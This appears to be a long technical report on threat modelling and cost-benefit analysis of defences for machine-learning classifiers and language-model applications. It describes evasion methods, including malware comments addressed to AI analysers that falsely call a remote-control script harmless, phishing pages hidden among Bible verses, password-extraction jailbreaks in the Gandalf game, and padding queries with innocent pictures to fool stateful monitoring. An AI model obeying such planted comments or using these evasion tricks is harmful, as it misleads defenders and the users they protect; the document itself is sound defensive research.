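*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary models with 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, whereas an ordinary classifier's accuracy usually falls to about zero under such an attack. However, the best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unmodified images.

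That comparison mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in design. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of exactly the same architecture, where published figures existed:

| Dataset | Permitted change | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
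| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many categories, and the loss is nearly twice as large. The paired models can still differ in training recipe and data, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

An organisation with a modest budget should expect lower accuracy than the best leaderboard results. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists recent methods on a small 18-layer network. One method from 2025 reached 82.27% clean and 50.75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas Bunzel reports 93.02% clean accuracy for a similar network with ordinary training.

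The amount of computation needed for adversarial training follows from the formula. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) describes a typical setup with ten attack steps for every update. Each step and the update itself require a forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the relative increase is larger still if the developer also needs a much larger network. Faster methods exist, but they are less robust. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a fast method from 2020 with a robust accuracy of 43.21% on the same leaderboard, compared with 70.69% for a method from 2023.

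Adversarial training adds computation during training, but the trained model needs no more computation to classify a picture than an ordinary model of the same size. The defender can put diffusion purification in front of an existing classifier without retraining anything, but every honest upload must then go through the denoising steps.

These robust accuracies apply only to the kind of change defined in the formula. Athalye and colleagues note that training against small changes to every pixel gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways. A robust accuracy of 75% at 8/255 is therefore no evidence of how well a model handles a sticker on a shoe, which changes a few pixels a great deal.

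### The leaf value for JPEG compression

Suppose an analyst wants the leaf value for a white-box attack on a classifier protected by JPEG compression. Without the defence, the attack in Wang and colleagues' test always succeeds, so the value is 1. Compression lowers it to 0.194 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.23) in the naive test, but only to 0.822 (0.79 to 0.85) in the adaptive test. This route's score is proportional to the leaf value, so it falls by 81% using the naive result and by 18% using the adaptive one.

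The adaptive value belongs in the tree if the attacker can learn about the preprocessing. If that is uncertain, the analyst can include it as a conventional step with probability $q$. An attacker who fails at this step can still use the naive attack, so the leaf value is

$$0.822\,q + 0.194\,(1 - q),$$

which is 0.51 for $q = 0.5$. For a white-box attacker, $q$ should be close to 1, since whoever obtained the model probably obtained the code around it too. Keeping the exact method secret wouldn't help much either. Wang and colleagues made their adversarial examples with a diffusion purifier as a stand-in, without using JPEG at all, and the pictures still got through.

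Even 0.822 may be too low, because an attack designed specifically for JPEG could succeed more often. Athalye and colleagues' attack on the 2018 transformations reached 100%, although it allowed a different kind of change. A cautious analyst would enter a range from 0.79 to 1.

These values do not belong in the proxy branch, because the attacker in this test had the real classifier. When Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and sent them to an adversarially trained one, only 0.4% worked. This agrees with Yamaguchi and Aoki's clothing tree, where adversarial training stopped most proxy attacks, even though a stronger query attack raised the overall score. Adversarial examples worked more often between different adversarially trained models, with an average success rate of 5.8%. A proxy attacker who expects adversarial training should therefore adversarially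 train the substitute too, and the analyst should test that version of the attack.

The choice of test can also change which defence looks better. Wang and colleagues ran a ten-step white-box attack on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, with the same permitted change of 4/255, and it succeeded on 32.2% of pictures. AutoAttack is stronger, but its figure for the average ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison is similar, at about 36%. An attacker is more than twice as likely to succeed against JPEG compression as against adversarial training if we use the adaptive value of 0.82 for JPEG. With the naive value of 0.19, compression looks safer, and it also takes much less computation.

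## Evidence from deployed systems and real attackers

Laboratory tests measure how often an attack works once launched. They can't show how many people try each route, who they are or how much effort they make, because the researcher decides all of that in advance. The route weights in an attack tree depend on this information. Yamaguchi and Aoki had to guess their weights, and only observation of deployed systems could replace those guesses.

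### Phishing pages that puzzled a detector

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. A security company also gave them data from its deep-learning detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 samples, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the attackers had used tricks known for decades. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* gives blurring, cropping and misspelling as examples.

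This is good evidence that crude tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare, because the sample contains only pages close to the decision boundary. A page that its author had pushed well past the boundary, as in Biggio and colleagues' formula, would never have reached the experts. A finished page also seldom reveals how its author found the alteration. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

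*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this rather than reporting a new search. It also says that outsiders normally can't query these detectors at all, which is a reason to expect few such attacks.

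Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best ones, instead of calculating which bytes matter. Square Attack does much the same with images. An attacker's lack of gradients is therefore no reason to give the query route a lower weight.

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam filter. Its first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The verdict combines several layers and is delayed, so an attacker can't easily tell which change helped. In an attack tree, getting past the other layers would be an extra step under an AND node. They don't report how many attacks each layer stops, so the analyst would have to guess the value of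 that step.

Researchers seldom study systems like this. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, just three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

### What outsiders can reach

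Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Each described one project, including what outsiders could see and what they could send to it. White-box evasion was possible for 4.1% of the projects, and black-box evasion for 34.6%.

The ratio is about one to eight, close to the one to nine that Yamaguchi and Aoki use when a tree has only white-box and proxy branches. This doesn't confirm their weights, because the survey counts systems on which an attack is possible, while the weights describe how often people carry out each kind of attack.

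The survey is more informative about query limits. Grosse and colleagues compared their answers with the smallest number of queries needed in 11 papers on black-box evasion:

| Queries an outsider can send | Share of respondents | Papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
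| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Few systems set their query limit at the number most of the attacks need, but an attack that needs 500 queries also works where the limit is 5,000 or where there is none. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would fit within the limits of about 24% of the systems, one that needs just under 100 would fit at least 29%, and one that needs only a handful could fit up to 44%. Newer attacks that use fewer queries can therefore be used against more systems, and they cost less on each one.

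Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but gave them no access to the outputs, the training data or the model. An attacker can't learn anything from queries to such a system, so they have to prepare the input elsewhere, without testing it on the target.

Practitioners can report only the access they know about, so their answers would miss a leaked model or a forgotten interface. Of the respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, and some attackers may be able to get the original model and use it as a proxy. The proxy route can then be much easier than the secrecy of the final model suggests. The sample also leans heavily towards Europe and North America.

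Neither this survey nor an earlier one reports how often attackers use each route. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), with 139 participants, did find that evasion and poisoning attacks occur in practice.

### Contests that counted queries

In public contests, people choose their own methods and the organisers can record every query. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes one in which nine entrants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Each page that fooled one detector earned a point, so the maximum was 70. If two entrants tied, the one with fewer queries ranked higher. These are six of the nine results:

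| Place | Points | Queries | Queries per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 | 143 |
| 5 | 48 | 301 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 | 36,741 |

The winners came from the security company Kaspersky. They considered a proxy attack but didn't have enough queries to copy the detectors, because a rival had already scored 70 points with 343 queries. They relied instead on their knowledge of phishing. Finally, they encoded the original page as text and hid pieces of it among Bible verses, which made the mix of characters look more natural.

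The same trick worked on all ten pages. With a limit of 50 queries per account, the team would have needed seven accounts to earn all 70 points, which would have cost $14 at the earlier price of $2 each. Later pages might have needed no search. An attack like this belongs under "universal", and a tree that counts the full number of queries for every adversarial example would overestimate its cost.

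Query counts also don't measure how long the attacker worked. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the winning team submitted its solution last, while the third-place team, which used almost twice as many queries, submitted first. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the third-place team's approach.

Kaspersky tried a proxy attack in the contest's malware track. The team trained a neural network on a public dataset and used its gradients to choose changes to malicious files. The changes worked well against models the team trained itself, but five of the six contest models still detected the files. The team found it more effective to alter the files by hand to resemble a harmless program, but some of the altered files no longer passed the contest's behaviour check, and the team finished sixth.

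The defenders' results also need caution, because the winning defensive model flagged most of the harmless programs that Kaspersky gave it, even though the contest had tested for false positives on a hidden dataset. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a newer contest, for Android malware, in which one track capped the false positive rate at 1%. That cap protects honest users only if the test files resemble their own.

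The scoring rules affect how people attack. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that entrants submitted files more slowly and seemed cautious after the organisers introduced the query-based tie-break. About 60 people registered, but only five got a working malicious file past any detector.

The organisers dropped the query count two years later. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022), the phishing track received 78,214 requests that year and a new face-recognition track received 891,640. Only the face-recognition winner had sent the most queries in their track. The 2021 phishing contest had received more queries than the 2022 one, about 123,000, because the entrant in last place sent 90% of them. A shop that set its route weights from logged queries could mostly be measuring one persistent, unsuccessful attacker.

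Researchers have also tested attacks on commercial services, where Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack again outperformed older attacks. Such tests show that an attack can work against a real product, but not whether criminals use it.

### Crimes, exercises and copied text

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue also collects case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new ones and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. EC-Council, a security training organisation, puts the total at 57. Many of these were tests by security professionals, although EC-Council calls them all "real-world".

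The clearest example of a criminal attack began in 2018, when two fraudsters targeted a Chinese tax authority's face-recognition system. They turned photographs into moving faces and fed these directly into the app through a modified phone, apparently with unlimited attempts. MITRE puts the losses at over $77 million. Another record, reproduced by the website PromptRiskDB, describes ProKYC, a tool for faking identity documents and selfie videos, which its sellers offered to criminals who wanted to open fraudulent accounts. This shows there is a market for such attacks, but not how often they succeed.

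Other cases came from defenders. In PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a red team (testers who play the attacker) prepared adversarial examples offline with the target model and then used them on the live service. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* is labelled "Exercise" because MITRE's own testers carried it out. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a newer case in which a biometrics company's red team got past identity checks in a test environment. Counts of the attack routes in these records would partly reflect what professional testers like to try.

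The best recent evidence about criminals comes from malware containing text meant to stop language models from detecting it. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 samples that Cisco's security researchers collected between January 2025 and July 2026. One early script gives an attacker remote control of the computer, but a comment addressed to AI systems says the script only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. Over the next 15 months, that comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts, from at least four groups or individuals.

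The best of these techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure belongs at an algorithm leaf, because the researchers ran those tests themselves. The copying is better evidence of attackers' habits. Someone who pastes in a ready-made sentence needs no model, queries or substitute, so the attack fits none of the three routes in Yamaguchi and Aoki's tree. The tree needs a fourth branch for blind attacks, which people reuse without testing them on the target. The weight of that branch is unknown, because the researchers searched specifically for such text and their 84 samples don't show what share of malware contains it.

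### Should a test limit the attacker?

Testing defences against the strongest attacker imaginable may be worthwhile even if most real attackers use simple methods. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. In a passage that *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* quotes, they call it "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially."

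The Blacklight defence stopped the standard query attacks, but adaptive ones beat it three years later. Attackers can also reuse published methods, as the copied malware comment shows. Secrets can leak too. The face-recognition company Clearview AI left source code and credentials on a misconfigured server, where an attacker could have obtained information about its model.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* replies that tests with unrestricted access skip most of the work of a real attack. Its example is a published attack on a hospital system that detects staff reading patients' records without a good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who is assumed to have white-box access to the detector. In the version with partial knowledge, this person also knows of 24,749 record requests from one week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only 140 in that time. Colleagues could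 supply more, but reaching the total would take about 177 such doctors. Anyone who could get all this information through the IT department could probably bypass the detector anyway.

The paper also argues that worst-case tests do not count defences outside the model, and it therefore tests simple monitoring on a small image classifier. Without monitoring, Square Attack eventually fooled an adversarially trained model in all 100 trials. Monitoring with a version of Blacklight that stored the last 50 queries reduced this to 13 trials.

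Attackers who sent enough innocent pictures between their real queries succeeded almost every time. The paper argues that they would first have to guess how many queries the record holds and then pay for the extra ones. That helps if each user has a separate record. If a busy shop kept one shared record of 50 queries, honest customers' uploads would push the attacker's queries out of it, and the attacker would not have to pay for extra ones.

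The two sides disagree less than it appears. The sentence from Athalye and colleagues is about computation, which attackers do on their own machines and a defender can't limit. Queries pass through the defender's system, so the defender can limit them. The two sides still disagree about whether the model and the details of its defences will stay secret. Secrecy is unlikely for a model anyone can download, and more plausible for one layer of Facebook's spam filter.

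Worst-case tests are suitable for choosing between defences built into a model, especially if the model is hard to replace or could cause serious harm. Realistic tests help with deciding on query limits, account checks and monitoring, and which weakness to fix first. A tree like Yamaguchi and Aoki's can use both kinds of test because it has separate leaves for the strongest attack's success rate and the chance of obtaining the model. Lowering the success rate because white-box access is rare would therefore count the same obstacle twice.

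### When nobody has recorded a success

A shop's own logs could supply better estimates than public databases, but a clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose the shop monitors 300 independent attempts at evasion and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. It falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

The record is therefore compatible with a success rate of about 1%. At 10,000 attempts a year, that would mean 100 successful attacks. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after $n$ attempts without a success is $3/n$. Yamaguchi and Aoki's score with the query limit was 2.79 × 10⁻⁵. Even if we treat that score as a probability per attempt, the shop would need about 107,000 failures in a row to support it.

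The calculation also assumes that the shop would notice every successful attack. If it notices only half, the upper limit doubles to 2%. Public incident databases rarely record the number of attempts, which is a more basic problem. A missing entry could mean that the defence works, that nobody attacked, or that nobody noticed or reported the attack.

Missed attacks distort the route weights too, since some routes are easier to notice. A query attack can leave hundreds of similar uploads in the log, while a proxy attack may leave only one. Here is an invented example with 100 attacks:

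| Route | Attacks | Share noticed | Recorded | Weight from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 60 | 50% | 30 | 0.88 |
| Proxy | 30 | 10% | 3 | 0.09 |
| White-box | 10 | 10% | 1 | 0.03 |

A tree with the recorded weights would exaggerate the benefit of a query limit, because it would assign 88% of attacks to the query route instead of 60%.

The shop can reduce this bias by checking a random sample of the photographs it has accepted. If a person finds a sneaker among the bags, the shop can look up the seller's earlier uploads. Hundreds of nearly identical photographs would suggest a query attack. A single upload could be a proxy attack, a white-box attack or an ordinary classifier error, and the shop would have to examine the picture to narrow that down.

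## Weighing security gains against accuracy and usability

Even if the shop knows exactly how many attacks a defence prevents, it can't decide whether to use the defence without knowing its drawbacks, much of the burden of which may fall on honest sellers. A defence can add errors on ordinary inputs, block or delay legitimate users, and use computing power and staff time. Attack scores usually leave out all four, as do Yamaguchi and Aoki's scores for the clothing classifier.

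### Measuring the costs

To measure the errors a defence adds, the shop runs the classifier with and without it on untampered photographs. For adversarial training, the right comparison is an ordinary model of the same design. Bunzel points out that papers on robust models rarely give the ordinary model's accuracy. Without it, a reader who sees that a robust model has a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by 2 points, which might be acceptable, or by 10, which might make the model unusable.

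The measured rate of wrongly blocked users depends heavily on whose inputs are sampled. Much of the recent work on this concerns language models, where the attack is often a jailbreak (a prompt written to get an answer that the developer has tried to prevent) and the defence is often a guardrail (a filter that checks prompts or answers). Jailbreaks resemble evasion attacks on classifiers because the attacker changes only the input, at the time of use.

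*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of one such filter on 5,000 random conversations with the chatbot Claude. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a month-long shadow deployment of its successor, which classified live traffic without affecting the answers. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, some of which were presumably harmful. A shop could test stateful detection in the same way before banning anyone.

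A filter that rarely blocks harmless prompts is of little use if it also misses most attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guardrails on both errors and finds none that does well on both. The LlamaGuard models blocked almost no harmless prompts but let through 78–96% of the harmful ones.

Most earlier studies of jailbreak defences measured only some of the drawbacks. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured refusals of safe prompts, accuracy on tasks and the amount of text processed for 11 defences. One defence, Self-Defend, has the model examine each prompt before answering. With Gemma, it cut the share of unsafe prompts accepted from 11% to zero but refused more than half of a set of safe prompts that contained sensitive words. A simple filter for odd-looking text hardly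 affected accuracy on difficult tasks but refused many ordinary questions. SmoothLLM, which processes each prompt several times, required the most processing.

The extra computation a defence requires is easy to measure, but the figures are easy to misread. The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The figure for its successor is 3.5%, but this is relative to the previous filter system, so the two percentages have different baselines. Staff time is roughly the number of alarms multiplied by the minutes each one takes.

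### Expected loss and the break-even point

If the shop can put all these costs in the same unit, it can add them to the damage from attacks. Its expected loss over a year is

$$L = A\,s\,D + N\,e\,c + K.$$

$A$ is the number of attack attempts, $s$ the share that succeed and $D$ the damage from one success. $N$ is the number of legitimate uses, $e$ the share in which the defence causes an extra error or block, and $c$ the cost of one such case. $K$ is the cost of running the defence, including computing and staff. Without the defence, $e$ and $K$ are zero.

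If the defence lowers the success rate from $s_0$ to $s_1$, it is worth having when

$$A\,(s_0 - s_1)\,D > N\,e\,c + K.$$

When running costs are negligible, this simplifies to

$$\frac{D}{c} > \frac{N\,e}{A\,(s_0 - s_1)}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of honest users harmed for each attack prevented. The defence is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more damage than that many ordinary errors.

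With a query limit in place, adding adversarial training lowered Yamaguchi and Aoki's attack score by 1.48 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose that the shop has one million legitimate uploads and 10,000 attack attempts a year, and that adversarial training costs three points of clean accuracy. It then causes 30,000 extra errors and prevents 0.148 successful attacks:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.03}{10{,}000 \times 1.48 \times 10^{-5}} \approx 203{,}000.$$

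To justify the defence, one successful attack would have to do about 200,000 times as much damage as an ordinary error. If moving a misfiled sneaker to the right heading costs $1, the attack would have to cause about $200,000 in damage, which is hard to imagine when the result is a sneaker filed under bags.

Only the difference in scores comes from the experiment. The numbers of uploads and attempts are invented, and so is the loss of three points. The calculation also treats the attack score as a probability per attempt. It assumes that attackers try equally often with and without the defence, and that retraining costs nothing. Changing the assumptions changes the break-even ratio a great deal:

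| Change to the example | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 203,000 |
| Accuracy loss of 17.5 points | 1,200,000 |
| Accuracy loss of 0.1 points | 6,800 |
| One million attack attempts | 2,000 |
| Adversarial training prevents 50 times as many attacks | 4,100 |
| Accuracy loss of 0.1 points and 50 times as many attacks prevented | 140 |

The average losses Bunzel reports, including comparisons with closely related designs, range from 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and the permitted change. A few models lost almost nothing. The factor of 50 applies to a shop whose model anyone can download.

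The query limit does much better in the same calculation. It lowers the score by 1.02 × 10⁻³, or about 10 fewer successful attacks per 10,000 attempts. If the limit never leaks and wrongly stops one legitimate upload in a thousand, the break-even ratio is about 98.

High stakes alone don't justify a defence that lowers accuracy. If a hospital's classifier misses a case of pneumonia, the patient may suffer the same harm whether an attacker or an ordinary error caused it. The ratio $D/c$ is then close to 1, and a defence that causes thousands of ordinary errors for each attack it prevents makes patients less safe. The ratio is large when attackers can pick the cases that do the most damage, or when an ordinary error is easy to correct.

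### What counts as an attempt

An older calculation gives a far more favourable result for adversarial training. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, combined accuracy on clean and adversarial images into one rate. If a share $\rho$ of all inputs is adversarial, the classifier's rate of correct answers is

$$(1-\rho) \times \text{clean accuracy} + \rho \times \text{robust accuracy}.$$

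Adversarial training reduced a well-known CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. If errors on clean and adversarial images are equally harmful, the defended model becomes the better choice once about 17% of inputs are adversarial. This threshold implies that the defended model correctly classifies about 39 more of every 100 adversarial images than the original.

If a successful attack does 10 times the damage of an ordinary error, the break-even share falls to about 2%. At 100 times the damage it is about 0.2%.

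With the same gain of 39 in 100, the shop's 10,000 attempts and the assumed loss of three points, the break-even ratio would be about 8 instead of 203,000. Differences between the models and attacks can't account for most of the gap. In Samsinger and colleagues' calculation, every attempt is an adversarial image that has already reached the classifier. In Yamaguchi and Aoki's tree, the attacker must first complete other steps, such as getting an account or a copy of the model, and the low probabilities guessed for these steps shrink the benefit of any defence.

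The shop therefore has to measure the probability of success from the stage at which it counts attempts. If its logs contain 10,000 adversarial uploads, those attackers already have accounts, so multiplying by the probability of getting an account would count that obstacle twice. The tree's full score applies only to a count of everyone who sets out to attack, which no log records.

The number of attempts, $A$, may also depend on the defence. Samsinger and colleagues model the decision as a game in which the attacker can choose not to attack. An attempt is worthwhile only if the reward for success, multiplied by its probability, exceeds the cost of the attempt plus the expected penalty for failure. If a defence makes attempts no longer worthwhile, $A$ falls to zero and the defence prevents more than the fixed-$A$ formula suggests. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes an earlier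 game by Dalvi and colleagues, in which the cost of altering an input is also subtracted from the attacker's payoff.

Samsinger and colleagues suggest that the most influential factor in practice may be the largest share of inputs that an attacker can alter. This share is among the hardest factors to know, and they acknowledge that neither attacker nor defender knows it.

### When most alarms are false

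The small share of attackers also makes most alarms false, even with a good detector. Suppose 100 of the shop's one million sessions are attacks, and stateful detection catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest sellers, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.9}{100 \times 0.9 + 999{,}900 \times 0.001} \approx 8\%.$$

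If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the staff need about 91 hours to find 90 attackers. If the shop bans every flagged account without checking, it bans 11 honest sellers for each attacker.

Catching every attacker would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that when computer break-ins are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most of a detector's alarms false. Suppose a small network produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in 10 records. Even if the detector flags all 20 of those records, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 makes a third of the alarms false. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real.

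Axelsson worried more that staff would learn to ignore the alarms. If they did, attacks would go unnoticed however well the detector had performed in the laboratory. No one had yet studied this behaviour in computer security, but research on operators of power stations and similar plants suggested that most would have lost all trust in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

The same calculation can be applied to advertised figures. When Check Point (2025) announced an agreement to buy Lakera, which sells defences for language-model applications, it cited detection rates above 98% and false positives below 0.5%. At exactly those rates, with the same 100 attackers among a million sessions, the system would flag 98 attackers and about 5,000 legitimate users, so about 2% of its alarms would be real.

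A shop doesn't have to ban an account at the first alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is expensive while ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times. The shop could, for example, ban an account only after alarms in two separate sessions. If the alarms were independent and everyone came back for a second session, this rule would ban 81 attackers and one honest seller. But false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because an honest seller who uploads ten similar photographs of one shoe will probably do the same with the next.

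### A threat model with users in it

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) includes legitimate users in its threat model. The model, D-SEC (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model), is for applications built on language models. It treats attackers and users as separate groups, each with its own sessions. A session is a series of prompts and replies, so an attacker can learn from one reply before writing the next prompt.

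They measure security by the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers' sessions that end without a successful attack. They measure usefulness by the session completion rate, the share of legitimate users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. Calling these $Q$ and $R$, the developer chooses the defence with the highest

$$V = (1-\lambda)\,Q + \lambda\,R.$$

The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where only security matters and the best defence blocks everything, to 1, where the best defence blocks nothing.

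Pfister and colleagues leave the choice of $\lambda$ to the developer, but the expected-loss formula supplies a value. If $A$ and $N$ count sessions and running costs are ignored, both methods rank defences in the same order when

$$\lambda = \frac{N c}{N c + A D}.$$

With 100 attackers' sessions and a million legitimate ones, even an equal weighting ($\lambda = 0.5$) therefore implies that one successful attack does as much damage as 10,000 blocked legitimate sessions. If an attack does only 100 times as much damage as a blocked legitimate session, $\lambda$ should be 0.99.

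The data on attackers come from Gandalf, Lakera's online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, about 15,000 players sent 279,675 prompts. The game randomly assigned each player one of three language models, one of three uses for the chatbot, and an order for the main defences. Players had to enter the password to move up a level, so the researchers didn't have to judge whether an attack had worked.

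The prompts for legitimate users were 1,000 ordinary ones from a public dataset and 60 borderline ones written for the study. The borderline prompts, such as a question about how to protect a password, were harmless but likely to set off the defences.

Players solved fewer levels when the chatbot had a narrow job. With GPT-4o-mini, they solved 1.50 levels on average against a general chatbot, 1.12 against one that discussed only wizards, and 1.01 against one that only summarised text. The order was the same for the other two models. Pfister and colleagues ran the legitimate prompts only on the general chatbot, so they did not measure the effect on users who wanted something outside the narrow job.

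**Combined defences.** The three main defences were a search for forbidden words, a second call to the language model to check the exchange, and a long set of defensive instructions. To compare them, the researchers resubmitted the last prompt of each session to all three and left out attacks that a short instruction already stopped. All three defences blocked the same attack in only 14.5% of cases, so each caught some that the others missed. The rule for combining them matters a great deal:

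| Rule | Attacks blocked | Borderline prompts allowed | $V$ at $\lambda = 0.25$ | $V$ at $\lambda = 0.5$ | $V$ at $\lambda = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if any defence objects | 87% | 62% | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Block only if all three object | 15% | 99% | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Best rule for each $\lambda$ | varies | varies | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The prompts behind the 62% figure were written to cause false alarms, so the rate for typical users may be lower. In the game's top level, which used all three defences, GPT-4 wrongly refused 26.3% of borderline prompts but only 1.9% of ordinary ones. A developer needs prompts from the application's own users to know which figure is closer to the rate they would experience.

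Ending a session at the third flag would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past every defence, because the players had often triggered flags while working towards them. The researchers applied this rule to recorded sessions, so the players had no reason to avoid flags. In a live system, attackers could be more careful or return with a new account.

The harm to legitimate users depends on how often the defence wrongly flags their prompts. Over a session of 20 independent prompts, the rule would cut off about 0.6% of users if the defence wrongly flags 1.9% of prompts, but 93% if it wrongly flags 26.3%. Pfister and colleagues also assumed independent prompts, and gave legitimate users sessions as long as the attackers'. Real users may have shorter sessions, which would reduce the harm. But their prompts may not be independent, since a student with homework on ciphers would ask several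 suspicious questions in a row.

### Worse answers without a refusal

The session completion rate counts only blocked prompts, but Pfister and colleagues found that a defence can change answers without blocking anything. They compared replies to ordinary prompts with and without defensive instructions. With GPT-4, the long instructions shortened the median reply by about 15%, although they caused wrongful refusals on only 0.2% of prompts. The short instruction shortened it by about 2%.

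Length is only a rough sign of lost quality, because a shorter answer isn't always worse. The researchers also measured how similar the replies were in meaning, which shows that the replies changed but not whether they became less useful. Tasks with known correct answers, like those Zhang and colleagues used, are a better test. For the shop, counting blocked uploads would likewise miss the extra errors the classifier makes when uploads are blurred first.

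D-SEC comes from researchers at Lakera, who had a commercial interest in the conclusion that developers should combine several defences and adapt them to each session. They published the attack data, so others can check the analysis. They also warn against using the results to rank types of defence, because they had put more effort into the long instructions than into the language-model check. The percentages may also not carry over to other applications, because extracting a password is a narrow task.

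### Weighted score, Pareto front or fixed limit

A weighted score such as $V$ or the expected loss is the best basis for decisions when the owner knows the costs and has to make many similar choices. A payment company that records its fraud losses and the cost of each wrongly declined customer could use one to adjust a threshold every week. When the estimates are poor, a single score doesn't show how easily the preferred option could change. In Pfister and colleagues' data, blocking when any defence flags an input scores higher than blocking only when all three do if $\lambda$ is below about 0.66, and lower if it is above that. A shop that is unsure of the number of attacks by a factor of ten can't estimate $\lambda$ that precisely.

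Choosing the rule with the highest weighted sum can also exclude a sensible compromise. Suppose a fourth rule blocked 50% of attacks and allowed 80% of borderline prompts. Neither of the two simple rules beats it on both measures, but at every possible $\lambda$ one or the other has a higher $V$. A developer who needed at least 75% of borderline prompts to get through might still prefer the fourth rule.

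A Pareto front would show the trade-off between security, accuracy and usability. This is more useful when people disagree about how to weight them, or when losses in accuracy and usability have no common unit. Bunzel likewise reports clean and robust accuracy separately, arguing that the trade-off between them has two dimensions.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of 15 jailbreak defences and recommended three, each for a different priority:

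| Priority | Fall in attack success | Change in answer quality | Size of added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion parameters | 2.16 s |
| Answer quality | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion parameters | 0.48 s |
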